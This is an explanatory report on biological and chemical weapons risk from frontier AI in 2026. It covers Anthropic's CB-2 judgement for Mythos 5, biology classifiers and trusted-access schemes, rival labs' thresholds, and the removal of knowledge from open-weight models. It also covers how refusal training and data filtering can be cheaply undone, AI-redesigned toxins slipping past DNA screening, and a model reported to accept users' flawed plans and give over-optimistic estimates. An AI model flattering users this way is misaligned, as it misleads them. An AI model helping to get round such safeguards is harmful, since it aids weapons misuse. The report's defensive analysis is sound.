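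Two computer-based tests that Anthropic ran with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics also pointed towards CB-2. In one, models had to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies, would assemble properly. Some models did worse when given potentially misleading training data, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign of better scientific judgement than its earlier models had.

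The other test was to analyse a set of biological sequences and design better ones. On average, Mythos 5 did better than three quarters of the 57 people who had taken the same test, all from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The result may understate what Mythos 5 can do, because the model was limited to one million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). These cost at most $50 at the launch price, and a well-funded team would spend far more. When Anthropic gave the model more time and the results of earlier attempts, it improved on most measures.

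The evidence against CB-2 came mainly from watching people use the model. In one trial, five teams of three wrote plans for a catastrophic biological attack, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. Across the exercises, the model was good at combining published knowledge but rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new. It tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. It also accepted users' plans after identifying flaws in them, and gave optimistic estimates that it withdrew when challenged.

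Anthropic also urged caution about high scores because models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and because getting the best out of them still takes expertise in both the science and the use of AI. The company had not tested any of the designs in a laboratory, so it could not tell whether they would have worked.

The finding about new ideas is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which called Mythos 5 the company's first model to "consistently produce novel, compelling scientific hypotheses". In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from weaker models about 80 per cent of the time.

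Both accounts can be true, because the scientists compared the model with other models rather than with leading experts, and a project needs many good decisions after the first good hypothesis. But weak ideas were one of the two limitations that Anthropic thought counted most against CB-2, and the launch announcement makes that limitation look less certain.

Chemistry received more attention than in the company's earlier system cards. Seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better, although three people are a very small control group. Expert testers also rated the model's help with chemistry higher than its help with biology, even though it made arithmetic errors and could not reliably write or check the standard notation for molecules. This supports Hersman and Nelson's argument that companies should not use biological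 tests as a substitute for chemical ones.

Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and wrote that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It rated the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

### How the diversions work

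Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company added much broader classifiers for Fable 5, saying that it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research and that its models had become better at real scientific work.

When one of the new classifiers detects a restricted subject, Anthropic's apps send the request to a weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly receive a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have the weaker model answer instead. For most people, getting an answer from the weaker model is less annoying than a flat refusal, since it can still answer many harmless questions well.

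At launch, the new classifiers covered almost all of biology. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, called the range of diverted questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic later explained that it had expected users to be frustrated. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers, making programmers and lawyers wait because of a problem in biology.

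Anthropic reported that the classifiers, including those for cybersecurity, interrupted fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The rules affected biologists badly, but this is not visible in the average. If one user in fifty were a biologist and the classifiers interrupted every one of their sessions, this would add only about two percentage points to the average.

Opus 5 has replaced Opus 4.8 as the weaker substitute, and Anthropic treats it as CB-1 too. Passing it a question about a known weapon would therefore be unsafe without the older, narrower classifiers, which Anthropic uses on all its recent leading models. Diverting questions to the weaker model mainly limits what a trained scientist can get. In the influenza case, for example, the researcher who had to rely on weaker models received mostly clerical help.

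Anthropic began keeping all conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to help detect misuse spread over many requests, including the conversations of business customers who could previously avoid this. Like other developers, it pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), and it accepts that it probably can't prevent them all.

### The August revision

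On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Its staff rewrote the rules defining which subjects are allowed, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and used the new rules to produce training examples. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology-related requests.

Fable 5 can now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work. It still doesn't itself answer questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists and drug developers therefore can't yet use it for their research. The company also still blocks some questions that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

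Anthropic cites captopril to show how closely medical research can resemble dangerous work. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

The 85 per cent figure measures how much less often the classifier interrupts people, not how many dangerous requests it still catches. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous. The new one would divert 150, which could include all 50 or only a few. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gave no detection rate, although the company had given one for its nuclear classifier.

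### Verification for life scientists

Anthropic had exempted some users from its classifiers before. In May 2025 it described checking by hand whether an organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. The stricter rules for Fable 5 made such exemptions much more important, because a biologist without one could not use the company's best model for professional work.

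The exemptions took time to arrive. The launch announcement promised a programme for a small number of researchers "in the coming weeks". In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company had enrolled the first participants in a scheme it was setting up with the US government. Everyone else working in biology and chemistry was still limited to the Opus models, and so had less use of the new model than people in fields such as law.

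Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos and other Claude models with looser biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company had expanded the programme by 9 November, and organisations could apply to join. Anthropic originally planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for these users. Loosening them seems wiser, because the company can still block the most dangerous requests if it approves the wrong person or someone steals an approved user's password.

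Access rules do not stop a government that steals the model. Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of obtaining the model's biological abilities without safeguards, though the company did not believe that any state was prioritizing this. Even so, the attackers that CB-2 mainly concerns are also the most able to avoid the classifiers entirely.

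### Criticism of the CB-2 decision

Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the launch, saying that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among the changes to its policy.

Reviewing that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that the new wording covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts. A model that instead made existing experts much faster or more likely to succeed might be just as dangerous. The objection is serious because Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 probably can speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. The model might well have met a threshold that counted such help.

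Mowshowitz also argued that a company should need much stronger reasons to relax its rules when a release depends on them. Setting a threshold in advance is meant to commit the company before it has a product to sell. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made sensible release decisions, whatever the wording of their policies.

Another weakness is that much depends on a few people. The main human tests of Mythos 5 involved ten chemists, six biologists in the crop exercise and 15 people in the attack-planning trial, as well as panels of expert testers. Anthropic regards its automated biology tests as early indicators that aren't conclusive on their own, so the decision depended on these people's opinions of the model's ideas and judgement. Such tests are slow and expensive, while Anthropic released new versions of the model in both September and November.

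More experts would help, and so would an outside reviewer who could see the unpublished evidence. Deloitte, a consultancy, ran one of the expert panels for Mythos 5, but Anthropic made the final decision. Anthropic's policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request an external review of its risk reports. According to Mowshowitz, the trust did not request one for the August report.

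The AI news site gentic.news argued more broadly that uncertainty in such frameworks tends to lead to a finding of "not crossed". For CB-1, Anthropic assumes that a capable model has reached the level unless strong evidence suggests otherwise, but for CB-2 it classified a model near the threshold as below it. With a yes-or-no threshold, a model with a 40 per cent chance of having crossed gets the same label as one with a 1 per cent chance. The site recommends intermediate warning levels, which would let a company respond to a growing risk before it is sure that a model has crossed the threshold.

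The best reply to these critics is that Anthropic restricted research biology in Fable 5 because of the CB-2 risk, even though it had decided that the model was below CB-2. A different label would probably have changed very little for a member of the public using Fable 5 in June.

The reply is weaker over the longer term, because a company can relax a voluntary precaution whenever it likes but must at least explain why it is abandoning a commitment. Anthropic also left its existing security controls unchanged, so its extra caution did more to prevent misuse by customers than theft by a state.

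Safeguards can also fail to cover some conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report disclosed that the biology classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The lapse ended before Fable 5 launched and is not evidence that any contractor misused a model, but it shows that a safeguard can be missing from a large part of a company's operations for 11 months.

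### The later Claude models

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2.

For Mythos 5.2, it ran larger exercises. Sixteen people worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 worked on one about rare-earth metals. Most participants (13 and 14, respectively) said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate for Mythos 5's crop exercise was much higher, but the tasks differed, so this does not mean the newer model was worse.

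No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which was the most reassuring result. The model was good at reviewing the literature and analysing data, but it exaggerated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Experts had found much the same faults in Mythos 5.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what score would have changed it. Anthropic should answer this before its next release. If the company stated, for example, that an average feasibility score of 6 would count as strong evidence for CB-2, outsiders could see when scores were nearing the threshold and would notice if the company moved it. Mowshowitz also doubted that the current method would detect a sudden improvement in advance. After a model's release, someone might find a way to make up for its poor judgement, perhaps by having several copies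 check one another's work, and the earlier test results would then be out of date.

### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it meaningfully helps people with basic relevant training make a known threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one from start to finish without human involvement.

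OpenAI's High level is close to Anthropic's CB-1, but its Critical level is worded differently from CB-2. Critical covers help that enables an expert to do something new, whether or not the model replaces anyone. OpenAI measures help towards the High level against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so other chatbots can't raise the baseline and make a new model look less dangerous. But over time, the comparison becomes less useful for judging how much a new release adds to the existing risk.

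OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High, from Sol, the strongest, to Luna, the cheapest. A year earlier, OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent the same rating as a precaution. The rating no longer separates the company's most capable models from its small ones, so OpenAI has to use other means to decide how strict to be with each.

It trains the models to refuse dangerous requests. For Sol and Terra, the middle version, it also runs classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. Other systems scan certain conversations for unsafe answers and look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

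Like Anthropic, OpenAI reserves its models' most sensitive biological capabilities for users it trusts. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. Reviewing those controls is a sensible way to check that a laboratory can handle dangerous information, but the program excludes good scientists whose institutions have no service agreement.

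With GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI added a feature that lets the model refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Anthropic instead restricts everyone in research biology until they prove who they are. OpenAI's approach is more convenient for honest scientists, but it depends on noticing dishonest ones, and Anthropic's biological cases suggest that such users' conversations may look ordinary.

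### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI let SecureBio, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, examine GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions for this testing. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored higher than any human expert on all four tests of biological knowledge. On the test of facts that only a handful of specialists know, it scored 68 per cent, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

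SecureBio's biologists found that the model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human input because of its limited judgement. Anthropic's testers had noticed a similar weakness in Mythos 5. The agreement is useful because SecureBio is a separate organisation and was testing a different company's model.

SecureBio separately tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI released the model to a limited group on 26 June. It used harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts. The model refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts and answered 99 per cent of the harmless ones properly. The best models in the same test refused more than 90 per cent of the high-risk prompts by combining their own refusals with separate filters.

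GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse about one in three high-risk prompts, compared with fewer than one in ten for the best models. Its score for safe prompts is excellent, but the two figures have to be read together, because a system that blocked every question about biology would refuse all the high-risk prompts and answer none of the safe ones. Fable 5's biology classifier behaved roughly like this at launch. In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI leaned towards usefulness, while Anthropic leaned towards caution.

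SecureBio's summary gives no figure for the dual-use prompts, where the choice is hardest. It also doesn't specify which of OpenAI's filters were active during the safeguard test, so the 66 per cent may not describe what the public got when the model became widely available in July. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the score shouldn't be applied to either.

Good tests of biological safeguards are also hard to staff. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that most expert red teamers can't judge whether a biological answer is harmful, while most biologists have little experience finding weaknesses in AI models. The company therefore puts both on the same teams for its most sophisticated tests.

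### Google's alert thresholds

Under Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, a model reaches the main CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

The company also sets lower alert thresholds to identify models that may be approaching a critical level. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on hard problems, had enough technical knowledge to reach the CBRN alert threshold. It had not established that the model had reached the critical level.

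This resembles the intermediate warning that gentic.news recommends. With such a level, Anthropic could have classified Mythos 5 as close to CB-2 without deciding whether it had crossed that threshold. However, a warning is only useful if it leads to action, such as stronger safeguards or an outside review.

In 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro provided minimal CBRN uplift. Google has since released Gemini 4, and the finding may no longer hold, given the rapid gains that SecureBio and Anthropic measured in other companies' models.

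## Removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models

Anthropic can divert a question about virology, and OpenAI can be stricter with a user it distrusts, because their models run on computers that the companies control. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and run the model privately. The developer can't take back a downloaded copy or see what people ask it. The main remaining option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Experiments since 2025 show that developers can do this with little harm to a model's other abilities, but that someone with the right data can often undo it using few resources.

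### Why the usual controls fail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that monitoring, classifiers and account bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer loses once the weights are public. Checking users before they download doesn't help for long either, since one approved user could pass the files to everyone else.

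Training a model to refuse dangerous requests works a little better, because this behavior is built into the weights that people download. But AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model is harder to misuse if its training data leaves out a dangerous subject. Researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and the open-model research group EleutherAI trained several models from scratch, one on a full collection of text and the others on versions with most of the documents on dual-use biology removed.

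The strictest filter was a crude one that discarded any document containing two or more terms from a list. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent from a shorter final stage. In a more careful version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and cleared about half. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

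O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test to measure what the models had learned about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right on this test, compared with an expected 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

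The models lost no measurable ability in common sense, reading comprehension or 53 academic subjects outside biology. They did lose some useful scientific knowledge. The test of unwanted knowledge includes questions about the viruses that carry gene therapies into cells, and a model that fails those questions is safer but less helpful to some medical researchers.

The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion. The team also stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50 per cent on the original test. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology, and an experiment on small models can't rule that out.

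Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behaviour. Other teams that removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can be abusive without specialised knowledge, while precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can catch.

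### Retraining and supplied documents

The team then trained the filtered models on the removed subject to see how long they took to catch up with unfiltered ones. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after training. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly disabled a rival safeguard. Many organisations adapt open models for ordinary purposes and could accidentally remove a safeguard that fragile.

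A filter that is ten times better than a very weak safeguard may still be weak. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the resistance test.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is not a great obstacle, but they think data is a bigger one. The harmless test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to create, and they think a collection of dangerous material might be harder to assemble. If so, filtering would be most effective against novices, who don't know which documents matter, and least effective against a state laboratory that already has them.

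A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues asked their filtered models 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each, the models did well. A model that can search the web might find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same search tool could find them too, so the extra help may be small. Zhang and colleagues' trial offers some support, since AI gave beginners no advantage on a virology task when everyone had the key paper. But a model that explains a difficult paper could help someone who wouldn't have understood it alone.

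A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes restricted subjects, made the filtered models less able to use passages supplied to them. None of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied passages.

### OpenAI's worst-case assessment

OpenAI instead tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing. They trained away the model's refusals and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology.

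The altered gpt-oss model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and OpenAI had rated o3 below its High level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers therefore concluded that gpt-oss would not reach High for biological and chemical weapons, even after such training.

The altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, but that is only partly reassuring because o3 had already beaten most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, which is some evidence that it couldn't reliably guide a beginner through such a procedure.

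OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, removing hazardous material and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found no clear difference in biology scores. The comparison is rough because the models differed in other ways, but it fits with the Deep Ignorance result. If 20 documents explain a fact, halving the data still leaves about ten for the model to learn from, so a filter has to remove nearly all 20 to make a difference.

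OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because some open models that people could already download were nearly as good at biology. Wallace and colleagues warn that this reasoning can fail over a series of releases. If ten developers in turn each release a model 3 per cent better than the last, each release looks harmless, but together they raise capability by 34 per cent. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach a High rating, which OpenAI has since given its cheapest GPT-5.6 model.

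### Biological models without viral data

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict what a mutation does or to design new proteins, and developers usually release them with open weights. Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, but its developers left out the viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) reports that this weakened its predictions about human viruses. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also excluded a large set of viral proteins.

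Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect of excluding viral data by training protein models of five sizes with and without it. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins and almost unchanged on others. The gap on viral tasks widened as the models grew. In predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36 per cent as much from increased size as the unfiltered ones did, compared with 99 per cent for non-viral proteins. However, most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. The loss was close to zero for some other families, so the average does not reliably indicate the effect on any particular virus.

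The exclusions were also cheap to reverse. Restoring the largest model's lost performance took at most about $80 of computing. A shortage of data for retraining might protect a filtered language model, but it protects a biological model much less because public databases hold many viral sequences.

Controls on biological data could help. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels of protection for pathogen data, based on how much the data could add to a model's dangerous abilities. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would leave most biological data open but treat some of it like sensitive health records. Such rules would work best for data that scientists haven't yet published, since nobody can take back sequences that thousands of laboratories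 already have.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. Although this material did not concern CBRN weapons, its removal shows that the approach has moved from small research models to leading commercial ones.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 per cent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

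The removal of training material may also be easier to reverse than the removal in Deep Ignorance. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added. The company probably removed material only from that added training, in which case the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

An attacker can also choose a similar model that still has the dangerous knowledge, so removing it from only one open model achieves little. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent of the same tasks.

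### Tests of open models on biology and chemistry

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testers at CAISI, describes the Chinese model as probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models they tested, though less often than other Chinese models. They graded how fully the model complied but not whether its answers were correct. CAISI also stressed that anyone running the model privately can get around its refusals, so the measured compliance is a minimum.

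An open model's capabilities therefore matter more than its refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the tasks. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to develop an attack when working as an agent.

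AI agents may also weaken the protection that filtering provides. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can make initial use of specialised biological software, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining agents with biological tools may create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone. A language model that knows little virology might still operate a tool that contains that knowledge, so filtering only the model or only the tool could leave a gap.

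There is much less evidence about chemistry. CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 covered biology and hacking but not chemical weapons, and Deep Ignorance was also limited to biology. Many developers do little testing of any kind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released since the start of 2025. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

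### What a few months are worth

Some people who accept open releases argue that open models trail closed ones by long enough for defenders to prepare. AISI measured the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against applying these figures to other subjects, but CAISI's comparison of overall ability also put the open model GLM-5.2 about six months behind.

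Trump and colleagues argue that such a period is useful only if defenders use it to fix something. In biology, they could update the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders, validate diagnostic tests or rehearse a public health response. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai did something similar for hacking, withholding the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. Two weeks may be enough to fix some software, but Trump and colleagues consider even 30 days a poor measure of readiness in biology, where assessing a risk can take months.

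The objection is that the lag between closed and open models only delays the problem. If open models trailed closed ones by as much in biology as they do in hacking, an open model as capable as Mythos 5, released in June 2026, would appear between October 2026 and January 2027, without Anthropic's classifiers. The lag could be longer, since AISI cautions that open developers may take longer to match the latest jumps in closed models.

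Whether the delay is long enough depends on how long the defence takes to put in place. With six months' warning, a new screening rule that takes four months will be ready in time, but a vaccine factory that takes three years will be two and a half years late. The delay is therefore valuable for quick defences, but governments have to start the slow ones before any model makes them urgent.

### The case for openness in science

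Open models have benefits that a company's online service can't fully match. AISI points out that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to a specific task and rely on it not to change. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and a biologist whose questions Fable 5 diverts can still use an open model. Open models also help safety research, because outsiders can examine them in ways they can't examine closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could study them.

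Removing biological data also hinders research on defences against disease, because a model that predicts viral mutations badly is less useful for designing vaccines. Not every virus model needs the same restrictions. *Protein Set Transformer* describes an open model for virus research that its developers judged low-risk, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in its training data infect humans.

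*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the proposed data levels to the start of the pandemic. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and companies began designing vaccines within days. Delaying such sharing by even a few weeks could cause many deaths, so any restriction on pathogen data needs a fast exception for outbreaks.

Trump and colleagues see a similar danger in giving early access to a few companies and government partners, which could protect the developer's commercial position as much as the public. They want access extended to public health laboratories and to scientists in the regions most exposed to outbreaks, and want developers to publish what changed before release.

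## AI-designed toxins and the screening of DNA orders

Making a dangerous biological design often means buying DNA, whether the design comes from an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook. The customer sends a company the sequence as a string of letters, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. The company can screen the order whatever software the customer used, so this safeguard still works when an AI developer has lost control of its model.

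A Microsoft-led study published in October 2025 found that AI could weaken the screening of DNA orders, but the makers of the screening software had fixed most of the problem before it became public. Companies that don't screen orders at all are a bigger problem, which software updates can't fix.

### How companies check an order

Screening starts with software that compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, the company checks who the customer is and why they want the sequence. Many customers have a good reason, since legitimate research often requires sequences from dangerous pathogens, as *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* points out. The company can then fill the order, ask for more information, refuse the order or tell the authorities.

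In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the purchase properly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* lists this among the episodes that exposed weak safeguards. Leading manufacturers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium promoted common rules for checking orders and customers, but for decades these remained largely voluntary.

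### The 2025 study and the software update

Many toxins are proteins, and DNA carries the instructions for making them. In autumn 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to ask what AI protein-design tools might mean for known toxins, according to the company's *The Paraphrase Project*. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that existing screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins.

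The team told the screening firms and the US authorities in confidence before publishing. In Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz describes the aim as working "quickly and quietly" with the people who could update the tools. Computer security researchers similarly warn a software's maker when they find a flaw and publish once a fix is available. The study appeared in the journal *Science* about two years after Horvitz first raised the question.

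The firms updated their databases and adjusted their software. GlobalSpec reported that in a second trial the tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) likewise reports that each tool still missed a few per cent.

The 3 per cent miss rate applies only to one set of test sequences and to the first part of screening, so it isn't an estimate of how many attacks would succeed. A company that also checks its customers has another chance to stop the order, and a buyer who gets the DNA still has to produce a working toxin and use it.

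The team did not make any of the proteins. It used OpenFold, an AI tool that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, to judge which designs would probably work. A protein can have the right predicted shape and still be unstable or harmless, so a predicted structure does not prove toxicity. The 2022 drug-discovery experiment had the same limitation. In this study, it affects both the reassuring result and the alarming one, because the team also used predictions to decide which sequences were the most dangerous. If those predictions were poor, the 97 per cent detection rate was measured on the wrong sequences.

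The update also wasn't a permanent fix, because design tools keep improving. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a June 2026 retest in which two of the four updated tools held up without further changes and upgrades improved the other two. According to a comment the Science Media Centre collected when the original study appeared, companies screen for proteins already known to be dangerous, and someone will have to solve the harder problem of recognising dangerous proteins that don't yet exist.

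One proposal is to mark AI-designed proteins so that DNA companies can recognise them. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has built a prototype watermark, SynthID Bio, that doesn't impair how the protein works. Such a mark would help a company trace an order to a design tool, but an unmarked protein could still be AI-designed, because many tools don't add a watermark.

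### Restricted release of the data

Scientists normally publish enough detail for others to repeat their work. Here that detail could have helped someone get past the screening, so the team divided its data and methods into tiers by sensitivity. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, manages access to the restricted material. Researchers who want the redesigned sequences must apply to IBBIS, which Microsoft does not control.

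This is trusted access applied to a scientific paper instead of an AI model. One clear advantage over restricting a model is that the dangerous part of the work is a fixed set of files that the team never made public. Keeping the files off the open web also keeps them out of the text developers collect to train language models, which is easier than filtering them out later.

Restricting access to the sequences makes scrutiny slower and limits who can do it. A scientist who doubts the 97 per cent figure can't simply download the sequences and check. The arrangement also depends on IBBIS approving the right people, and on every approved person keeping the files secure, possibly for decades. For this study the restrictions seem worth these drawbacks, because the main finding is useful without the sequences and the firms that needed them already had them.

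### Who has to screen in late 2026

The United States has gone furthest towards making screening compulsory, but only for some buyers. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

A 2024 framework had also tied research funding to screening, but it relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and the replacement came 15 months after that deadline. The 2024 framework's first stage was originally due to start on 26 April 2025, nine days before Trump's order, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

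Under the new policy, suppliers must send orders through a screening service that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will publish a list of qualifying suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NIST will also run red-team tests on screening services and suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against their whole institution.

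*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage by Science, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He also warned that NIST has much to do in a short time without assured funding. Verification is the most valuable part of the policy because a supplier that says it screens may be using outdated software, and the 2025 study showed how much an update can matter.

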